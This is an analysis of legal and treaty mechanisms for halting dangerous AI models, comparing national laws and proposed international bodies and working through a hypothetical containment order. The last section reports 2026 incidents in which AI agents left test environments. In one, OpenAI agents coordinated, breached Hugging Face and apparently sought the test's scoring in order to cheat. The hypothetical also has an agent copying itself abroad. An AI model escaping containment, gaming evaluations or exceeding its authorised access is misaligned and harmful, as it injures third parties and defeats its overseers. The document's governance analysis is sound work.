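A training run is even harder to cover, because nobody is using the model yet. The Act's code of practice asks developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development. That gives the Commission some influence over training if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. But if the Commission objected, the developer could give up the European launch and continue training.

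Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", so a developer cannot avoid the Act by describing a public trial as research. It is much less clear whether an agent's accidental escape from a closed test would count as real-world testing.

### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in a parliamentary answer (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most have technical backgrounds. Christoph considers the office badly short of resources and cites Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Few outside experts can evaluate a frontier model and have no ties to its developer.

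The Commission has good reason to begin with talks because its team is so small. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when those discussions are not enough. If a developer offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Italy's competition authority settled with DeepSeek in much the same way.

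This approach suits a disagreement about documents or testing methods, but it gives less indication of how the office would handle a running agent. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that formal cases will be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but took about two more years to impose a fine.

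### American law: reports and penalties

California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models, a question the AI Act leaves open. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

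Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court to penalize a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own safety framework, but no official can order a halt. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely.

Foreign victims count when a developer assesses its risks under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it does not require the harm to happen in California. But foreign victims cannot sue under it, and California has no duty to warn their governments. The developer might not have to report the attack on the water company if nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues,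 cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are too small to report separately.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a prosecutor who wanted to stop a model would need a court injunction under another law.

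The federal government has no equivalent statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes what US federal agencies can do now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI evaluate their models, but CAISI cannot license a model or block its release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The order encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release,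 but they can decline.

The government has acted much more forcefully under export-control law. In 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. This was closer to a containment order than anything in the state laws, but its purpose was to protect American security. Export controls govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they would be an awkward way to protect a foreign water company from an agent that an American company was running in the United States.

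### China: power over public services

Chinese officials have a clearer power to stop an AI service. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies and companies block it in China.

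These powers apply to services for the public in mainland China. The measures expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so they do not cover a model in training or internal use. They also do not mention victims abroad. Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but set out no procedure for halting a training run.

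Beijing probably has more power than the written rules give it, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse an informal instruction to stop training. But the government might not know when to give one. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese body has clear responsibility for evaluating the risks of frontier models. In the United States, the agency that knows most about testing these models has no authority over their release, and the security agencies with more authority know less about evaluating them. An affected state that needed help quickly might struggle to find the right office in either country.

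### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, strategies and proposed legislation on general-purpose AI from their twenty jurisdictions, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They recorded individual provisions rather than whole laws because many laws cover several subjects. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded that too.

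Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required companies to evaluate the models they develop.

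These governments regulate similar subjects, but their rules differ greatly in legal force. Binding duties mostly fall on businesses that use or buy AI, online platforms, and companies that regulators already supervised for other reasons. The prohibitions cover uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as they cover its capabilities, so regulators usually have to wait for misuse before they can act. In the water company example, D could probably punish a local business for using a dangerous agent more easily than it could require the foreign developer to test the agent.

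A count of provisions does not measure how well a government enforces them, and it gives a detailed duty the same weight as a vague one. A government may also have general powers under laws that don't mention AI, such as emergency or computer-crime laws, that would let it seize a server. The study is therefore better evidence of what governments require from developers than of everything they could do in a crisis.

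Schwab and colleagues discuss the more sceptical view of Anton Leicht, who thinks these governments have little chance of constraining foreign developers and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. They respond that governments can fix gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. The two positions are partly compatible. A country can make its hospitals and water companies safer without any power over a foreign training run, though it would still be exposed to an agent that attacks from abroad.

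*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, found similar weaknesses in 24 countries. Using public information up to the end of August 2026, it rated most countries as relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Some of the clearest gaps were in cross-border exercises and information-sharing.

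### Controls on models in use

A regulator with clear legal authority still needs a technical measure it can order. Ansari rated his twenty controls on running models using a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. A second person rated seven of the twenty, giving five the same rating as Ansari and the other two a rating one point more cautious. The agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small.

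Technology that works in a company's product may fail against someone who wants to defeat it. Ansari therefore considered resistance from developers, the companies that run models, users, and people who retrain or adapt a model. The favourable ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability.

A government can often compel that cooperation on its own territory, but in the water company example D would need C's help with the servers running the agent. Ansari notes that an agreement between states could create shared certification authorities and mutual recognition, which no country can build alone. An inspector in D could then rely on a check C had already made.

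### A British proposal based on harm

A clause proposed for British AI legislation would cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose AI could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. Unlike the AI Act, it would cover foreign developers with no customers in the country. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests the clause in its summary of a meeting of experts, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held while the British government was preparing legislation.

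This resembles the effects principle, but the words "could have" would let regulators act before any harm occurs. They would also cover many companies, since almost any frontier model could foreseeably harm Britain in some way. To limit the resulting conflicts with other governments, Caputo and colleagues proposed that Britain accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. Britain would also offer free safety evaluations to developers of open-weight models, whose harms are harder to trace to the developer.

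If D had such a law, it could lawfully order the developer to stop the agent even though the company sold nothing there. But the order would have no more force in A, B or C than the Greek fine had in New York. Abroad, the order would mainly give D a clear legal basis for asking those states to help, which would matter most if they had agreed in advance to act on such requests.

| Jurisdiction | Main developers covered | Strongest power | Can officials halt training? | Do foreign victims count? |
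|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Those that place a model on the EU market | Recall or withdrawal, and emergency removal from the EU market | No express power | Only if the risk also affects the EU |
| California | Large frontier developers | Court penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes, in risk assessments, but they cannot sue under the law |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations | No | The law gives them no specific remedy |
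| US federal government | Those that volunteer for testing; all of them under export controls | Ban on access by foreign nationals | No express power in the AI measures | No |
| China | Those that offer services to the public in mainland China | Suspension or blocking of a service | No express power in the AI measures | The rules do not mention them |
| Other jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues | Few; most duties fall on users, buyers and platforms | Varies by country | The study found no binding duty even to evaluate a model | The study did not cover this |
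| United Kingdom, as proposed by Caputo and colleagues | Those whose systems could seriously harm the UK | Direct action to prevent harm in an emergency | Possibly, within the UK | No, the test is harm to the UK |

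## 2023 to 2026: proposed international bodies and the powers they would need

Under the clause proposed for Britain, D could order a foreign developer to stop its agent but would still have to ask A, B and C to enforce the order. Since 2023, researchers have designed several international bodies through which states would agree in advance to help enforce such orders. The designs differ most over who gives the order and what happens to a developer or government that refuses.

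### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would agree minimum safety standards with national regulators, then check whether each country has put them into law and can enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to that country. The design borrows from the regulation of aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering lists.

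Sanctions often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country could lose its own certificate if it kept trading with an uncertified one.

National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would help protect trade secrets and allow a quick response when a developer breaks the rules. The scheme does not strictly need a treaty, because the binding rules are in each country's own law. But it covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by putting it under military control.

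In the water company example, the organisation could threaten to withdraw A's certificate for failing to control the developer. That might persuade A to regulate better over the following months, but it would not stop the agent. Individual governments can act faster within such a system. After an airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped its flights to and from the airport without waiting for ICAO to decide. Similarly, C could switch off the developer's servers before the organisation met.

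### Safety institutes that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that comes closer to a containment order. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to accept audits of the model and of their own information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

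Many of these institutes already exist, including in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Governments would have to give the institutes new legal powers, since the American one, CAISI, cannot block a model's release.

The institutes would also depend on each other for evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. If the American institute judged an American model safe, the others might suspect it was wrong but have little evidence to justify a pause.

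The recommended treaty follows a review of earlier proposals, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Some would also allow only a joint international laboratory to build models above a second, higher threshold, much as Lilienthal's panel wanted an international authority to run the dangerous nuclear plants. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that such a monopoly should be reconsidered because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though states might lose some sovereignty.

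### A ban overseen by the United States and China

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft agreement. Under the current limits, set out in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. They would also prohibit additional training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. The agreement would cover computing clusters equivalent to as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

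The ban starts at a hundredth of the computation that California uses to define a frontier model, so developers could no longer train frontier models as they do now. As in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, inspectors would only have to find the forbidden activity. But the ban would also stop much harmless and useful work.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system. It would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own executive council votes to stop it.

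Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. A related draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The treaty's notes describe many of its numbers as guesses that need more study. The draft would let members use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against a state about to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined the treaty.

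The most recent proposal, Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), focuses on how to check what developers do. Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If so, a lack of knowledge need not prevent containment. But auditors can only report dangers, so someone else must have the authority to act on their reports.

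### What a containment order has to contain

An order must first define what has to stop. If it names only the agent that attacked the water company, the developer can start another one from the same weights. If it covers everything the developer runs, it may also cut off hospitals that use a different model. A better order would name the model, all copies of its weights and every agent built on it, and would say whether training of a successor must stop too. Compute thresholds are useful for deciding which companies to supervise, but they are too crude for defining what an order covers.

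The order also needs a legal basis that makes it binding, such as a treaty, a Security Council decision or a national statute, and it must be addressed to someone. Euratom's administrators could instruct ANF Lingen's staff directly, which is useful when only a few engineers hold the credentials. But only national officials can enter a building by force. The international body should therefore send the order to the developer and to the governments of A, B and C at the same time.

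The trigger and the standard of proof are harder to settle. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, though they accept that nobody can yet fully prove a model safe.

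An international body should probably use two standards of evidence. Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm would be enough for a short emergency order, while a longer order would require stronger evidence. To obtain that evidence, the body would need access to the developer's logs, test results and, in some cases, model weights. The developer should have to preserve all of these as soon as it receives an order.

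One official should issue the emergency order, because a council takes too long to assemble, and the order needs an expiry date. The Seabed Authority's Secretary-General can impose temporary measures for up to 90 days, which is a long time to shut down a company on suspicion. Seventy-two hours would allow a first investigation, after which a council would have to decide whether to extend the order.

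If council members need consensus to extend the order, the developer's home state can end it by refusing. The safer rule is to continue the order unless a large majority votes to lift it, but powerful states might not join on those terms. Trager and colleagues suggest weighted votes or permanent board seats as ways to attract them.

To carry out the order, national regulators need the legal power, the technical staff and a list of whom to call at each data centre before an emergency starts. The developer should be able to challenge the order before an independent tribunal within days, but the order should remain in force unless the judges suspend it. If the order proves unjustified, the developer should receive compensation from a common fund. Otherwise an official might hesitate to sign an order that could cost a developer millions of dollars a day.

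If a developer refuses to comply, the consequences should not depend on another long negotiation. Cloud companies could be required to stop serving the developer, and chip suppliers to halt deliveries. A government that protects the developer could lose its vote and trading privileges under the treaty.

| Element | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Civilian frontier AI | Models above a computing threshold | Training above set limits, and the clusters that could do it |
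| Binding force | National laws, with or without a treaty | Treaty | International agreement |
| Addressee | The state; its regulator deals with companies | The developer, through the institutes | The state, which must stop work on its territory |
| Trigger and proof | A country falls short of the standards | Audits show an unacceptable risk | Someone exceeds a limit |
| Information | Audits of countries, with optional monitoring of companies | Audits of models, security and management | Monitoring and challenge inspections |
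| Interim orders | National regulators can respond quickly | A pause, which would need a time limit | Less important, because the ban applies in advance |
| Voting rule | Open to negotiation | The institutes would need an agreed rule | Unanimity, at first between two states |
| Who carries it out | National regulators | National authorities, if given the power | Member governments |
| Review and compensation | National courts; compensation would need its own rules | Would need rules in the treaty or national law | Would need rules in the agreement or national law |
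| Refusal | Import bans and limits on chip exports | Would need agreed penalties | Sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort |

### One order, hour by hour

Suppose A, B, C and D have joined a treaty with these ten elements, and a duty officer at the treaty's agency can issue a 72-hour emergency order. The times below are invented.

At hour 0 the agent shuts down pumps at the water company in D. The engineers look for a mechanical fault, then suspect ordinary criminals. At hour 6 a specialist traces the commands to rented servers in C, and D calls the agency. A poorer country might have no such specialist and could lose a day or more. The agency would also lose time if the developer had noticed the agent's behaviour but had no duty to report it.

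At hour 8 the duty officer asks the developer and the cloud company in C for their logs. The developer replies that it isn't sure the agent is based on its model, and that A's privacy law prevents it from sharing customer data. The officer can't issue the order at this point if the treaty requires certainty, but if it requires reasonable grounds, the officer can rely on D's evidence and the cloud company's records and issue the order at hour 10.

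C's regulator receives it within minutes. If C's law requires a judge's approval and no judge is on call, the agent runs through the night. If the regulator can act first and seek approval afterwards, the servers shut down by hour 12. The water company can then begin restarting its pumps, unless the agent has already copied itself to another country.

B's officials must secure the weights at the training cluster without destroying evidence, and find out whether the developer keeps backups elsewhere. At hour 20 they discover a copy in a fifth country, where the order has no force because that country never joined the treaty. Staff at the developer's headquarters could delete the copy remotely, but by then the developer has asked a court in A to block the order on the grounds that A's parliament never made the agency's decisions part of national law. The judge agrees, so A's regulator can't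 compel the staff to help.

It is now hour 24, which a real case suggests is quick for a decision about a frontier model. In June 2026, according to War on the Rocks, the US government restricted two Anthropic models after a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and the company's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. That case involved only one government and a domestic company.

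The order expires at hour 82, 72 hours after the officer issued it, unless the council extends it. A opposes an extension, arguing that the attack has stopped and that its most valuable company is losing customers. If A has a veto, C must let the servers restart, even though nobody yet knows why the agent attacked.

### The Security Council route

A Chapter VII decision has a major advantage over a new treaty because it would bind all UN members, including the fifth country in the example. The Security Council could find that the agent threatens the peace, order provisional measures and require every state to cut off the developer. It could also create an inspection body, as it did for Iraq.

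The UN Security Council can also act quickly. On 2 August 1990, within hours of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, it demanded under Articles 39 and 40 of the UN Charter that Iraq withdraw, though Iraq ignored the demand.

If A is the United States or China, it could veto action by the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The Council might still be able to act if the developer were based in a weaker country, or if A wanted help finding copies of the weights abroad.

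A general resolution would be easier to agree on than an order against a particular company. Following the model of Resolution 1540, the Security Council could require every state to have a law that lets officials halt a dangerous model, keep a contact available at all hours, and warn threatened countries. The permanent members could accept this more readily because each would decide for itself when to use its law, but this also means the resolution would not force an unwilling home state to act.

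The Council could go further by authorising an official in advance to issue short emergency orders, which would continue unless the Council voted to stop them. A permanent member could then use its veto to keep an order in force rather than to block it, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. But each permanent member would first have to let the authorising resolution pass, knowing that the official might act against its own companies.

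So far the Council has mainly talked about AI. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the Council has debated the subject repeatedly, issued statements and heard warnings from company leaders and academics. It held another informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, but none of this binds developers or governments.

### The treaty route

A new treaty could include features the Council lacks, such as the power to give companies direct orders, a specialised tribunal and a voting rule without vetoes. States would consent to these before an emergency, when they do not yet know whether they will be the developer's home state or the victim. The United States and China, however, can already guess that they are more likely to be the home state.

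Negotiators would have to decide whether a containment treaty should wait for both the United States and China to ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. A containment treaty with a similar condition might never take effect. Without that condition, it could begin with a few willing countries, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but might not cover any frontier developer.

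A framework convention is a compromise in which states first agree on broad duties and an institution, then add detailed rules in later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, favour this approach because governments can join before they agree on everything. They also recommend listing the future protocols and their deadlines at the start. The danger for containment is that governments would accept the general duty to cooperate but leave the power to shut down a model to a protocol they never finish.

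The new agency would also take time to build. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was able to assign inspections to the IAEA, which was already more than ten years old. No similar body exists for AI.

The two routes can be combined. A small group of states could create the agency by treaty, and the Council could later require other countries to cooperate with it, as it required Syria to cooperate with the OPCW. This would extend the agency's reach, but a permanent member could still shield its own developer.

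### Why national law has to carry the order

José Medellín, a Mexican national, took part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, a right he had under a treaty the United States had joined. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case Mexico had brought, that American courts must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

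Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The majority held that the ruling was not law that American courts had to apply, although all the justices accepted that it bound the United States internationally. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice, and the majority read this as a promise of future action by the government. Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise, and the President could not create one alone. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although the International Court of Justice had ordered a delay the month before.

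An American developer could use the same argument against a containment order, saying that even if the order were valid under a treaty, Congress had not made it enforceable. A treaty can take effect in American courts without further legislation if its text and history show that it was meant to, but after *Medellín* it would be reckless to leave that question to a judge during an emergency.

A Security Council decision would face a similar problem. Members agree in the UN Charter to "accept and carry out" such decisions, but in 1976 a federal appeals court refused to let private citizens enforce one about Namibia. A 1945 law allows the President to carry out Council sanctions by restricting trade and communications between the United States and foreign countries or people in them. This would help against a foreign developer, but it does not clearly let the President halt an American company's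 training run in the United States.

Congress could fill the gap by passing a statute, but it might not be able to make every future order from an international agency automatically binding. A federal appeals court raised this problem in 2006 in a case about the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. The treaty's members meet to decide how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country may still use, and an environmental group argued that American regulators had broken one of these decisions. The court held that the decisions were political commitments rather than law it could enforce. If they were law, the judges reasoned, Congress might have unconstitutionally delegated the power to make American law to an international body.

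Congress has more freedom to delegate to an American agency than to an international body, provided it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A workable statute would therefore let the international body make a finding and require an American official to respond to it. The official might have two hours to issue a domestic order or explain in writing why the finding is wrong. The police could enforce the order, and the company could challenge it in an American court. Because an American official would make the final decision, the law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but a reluctant government could refuse to act.

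The U.S. Constitution also limits what the order can require. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They treat limits on releasing a model openly or offering online access to it as prior restraints (restrictions imposed before publication), which American courts rarely allow. An order to secure weights or disconnect an attacking agent should therefore be easier to defend than one that forbids researchers from publishing a method.

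Other home states would need their own legislation. In the European Union, judges would expect evidence and a chance for the developer to be heard, as they did for Yassin Kadi when the EU froze his assets. China's government could probably act faster, but a written law would give foreign governments more reason to believe that it would act at all.

### What enforcement adds to a treaty

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) offers the broadest evidence on whether enforcement clauses make treaties more effective. It reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and combines the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice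 that seemed able to improve the results.

This evidence supports giving a containment treaty real penalties, but it does not prove that they would work. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that accept strict enforcement may already intend to comply. The 224 studies also cover only a small part of more than 250,000 treaties, and few agreements outside trade and finance have strong enforcement. Success is even harder to measure for a treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster, because most years would pass without a disaster even if there were no treaty.

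Trager and colleagues cite this research to argue that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. That goes a little beyond the finding, which concerned treaties about trade or finance, not safety treaties that use trade as a penalty. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for their design. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, and every UN member eventually joined.

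However, industry could replace most of those chemicals at a reasonable cost. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If the United States and China see frontier AI as such a technology, a trade penalty may seem small compared with what they think they would lose by stopping.

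### Four objections

A body that can shut down an AI developer could also abuse that power. Trager and colleagues warn that a rival government might exaggerate a danger to slow a competitor or get a look at its technology, and they note that some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A national order can raise similar suspicions. Anthropic said the June 2026 letter restricting its models gave no details of the security concern. Three months earlier, according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk following its request for restrictions on the use of its models.

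Defenders of an international body can argue that written reasons, a short expiry date and a quick hearing would make an abusive order easier to expose, and that compensation would limit the damage. A treaty could also punish governments that submit false evidence. Even so, a developer might lose an important lead over its competitors in 72 hours. The power is easiest to justify if the treaty limits it to serious physical harm, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a system, and leaves out disputes about jobs, politics or what a chatbot says.

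Others expect such a body to be too slow. Uppsala University (2026) observes that the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would also find violations harder to identify, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The people best able to judge the difference are expensive to hire. Senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with about $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors.

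A treaty can partly address this by keeping technical limits in annexes that members can change without ratifying the whole agreement again. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest reviewing computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. The agency could borrow engineers from national institutes or hire its own at far higher salaries than the UN normally pays. But engineers on loan from a developer would have a conflict of interest, and governments that struggle to fund the OPCW may not want to pay million-dollar salaries.

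A more serious objection is that powerful states will refuse to join. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

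Trager and colleagues would pressure countries that stay outside by limiting their trade in chips and AI products. Like other schemes modelled on the FATF's list, this would work least well against the United States. MIRI would instead start with the two most powerful countries and have them pressure the rest. That fits the distribution of power better, but depends on an agreement that Chatham House thinks neither country will make.

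The legal case for using force against non-parties is also weak. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. Under the UN Charter, a government may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a large training run would rarely qualify as one. Bombing a data centre could also start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

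A government or company might develop a dangerous model in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines this problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Some checks could use existing hardware, while others would need large investments. Computing power makes verification easier because inspectors can measure it and few companies have enough for frontier work, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

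The case for verification becomes weaker as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models each year. A lower one catches them but brings many more ordinary users under inspection. MIRI thinks governments might have to set the limit as low as 16 chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now, without waiting for tamper-proof chips or other new equipment. Auditors who could read internal documents and interview staff would probably notice a large hidden project, because hundreds of people would have to know about it. But Chatham House says China cannot accept this access. Auditors in a company's offices would also not see a project that its government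 had moved to a military base.

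## July to December 2026: AI agents that left their test environments

In the hour-by-hour example, engineers in D trace the attack on the water company within six hours. Three real incidents in the summer of 2026 went differently, and in one the affected government heard nothing for almost twelve weeks. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Another OpenAI agent entered a health statistics database belonging to the Australian government. In each case the developer was using the agents for its own research or testing, so there was no customer whose access a regulator could have cut off.

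### Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. One of the two models that took part was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

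OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests before anyone outside the company was harmed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced this to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

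Between 11 and 13 July the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat.

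Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its part in the attack, asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI realised its involvement on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research computers, and told Hugging Face the same day. It informed the public on 21 July.

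OpenAI then took most of the containment measures that a regulator might have ordered. On 20 July it stopped the hacking test and cut the research machines' outside connections. By 23 July its teams had reported shutting down the whole family of research models and locking the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. OpenAI needed nine days to find all the versions even with full access to its own machines, and an outside inspector would probably have needed longer.

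Both companies are American, although Hugging Face also has an office in Paris. OpenAI's account of its response leaves out which country the research machines were in. If they were in the United States, it was the home, territorial and affected state, and an order would not have had to cross a border. But no regulator could have issued one, because neither California's SB 53 nor any federal AI measure lets an official halt a test. A prosecutor could have asked a court for a warrant or an injunction under other laws, but only after learning of the attack, and OpenAI did not recognise it until a week after it ended. The main problem was lack of knowledge of the attack, which a treaty on access to foreign data centres would not have fixed.

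Outsiders still know about the incident mostly through OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. OpenAI invited them, chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's response to the attack was outside their scope. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR admits that in some drafting decisions it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

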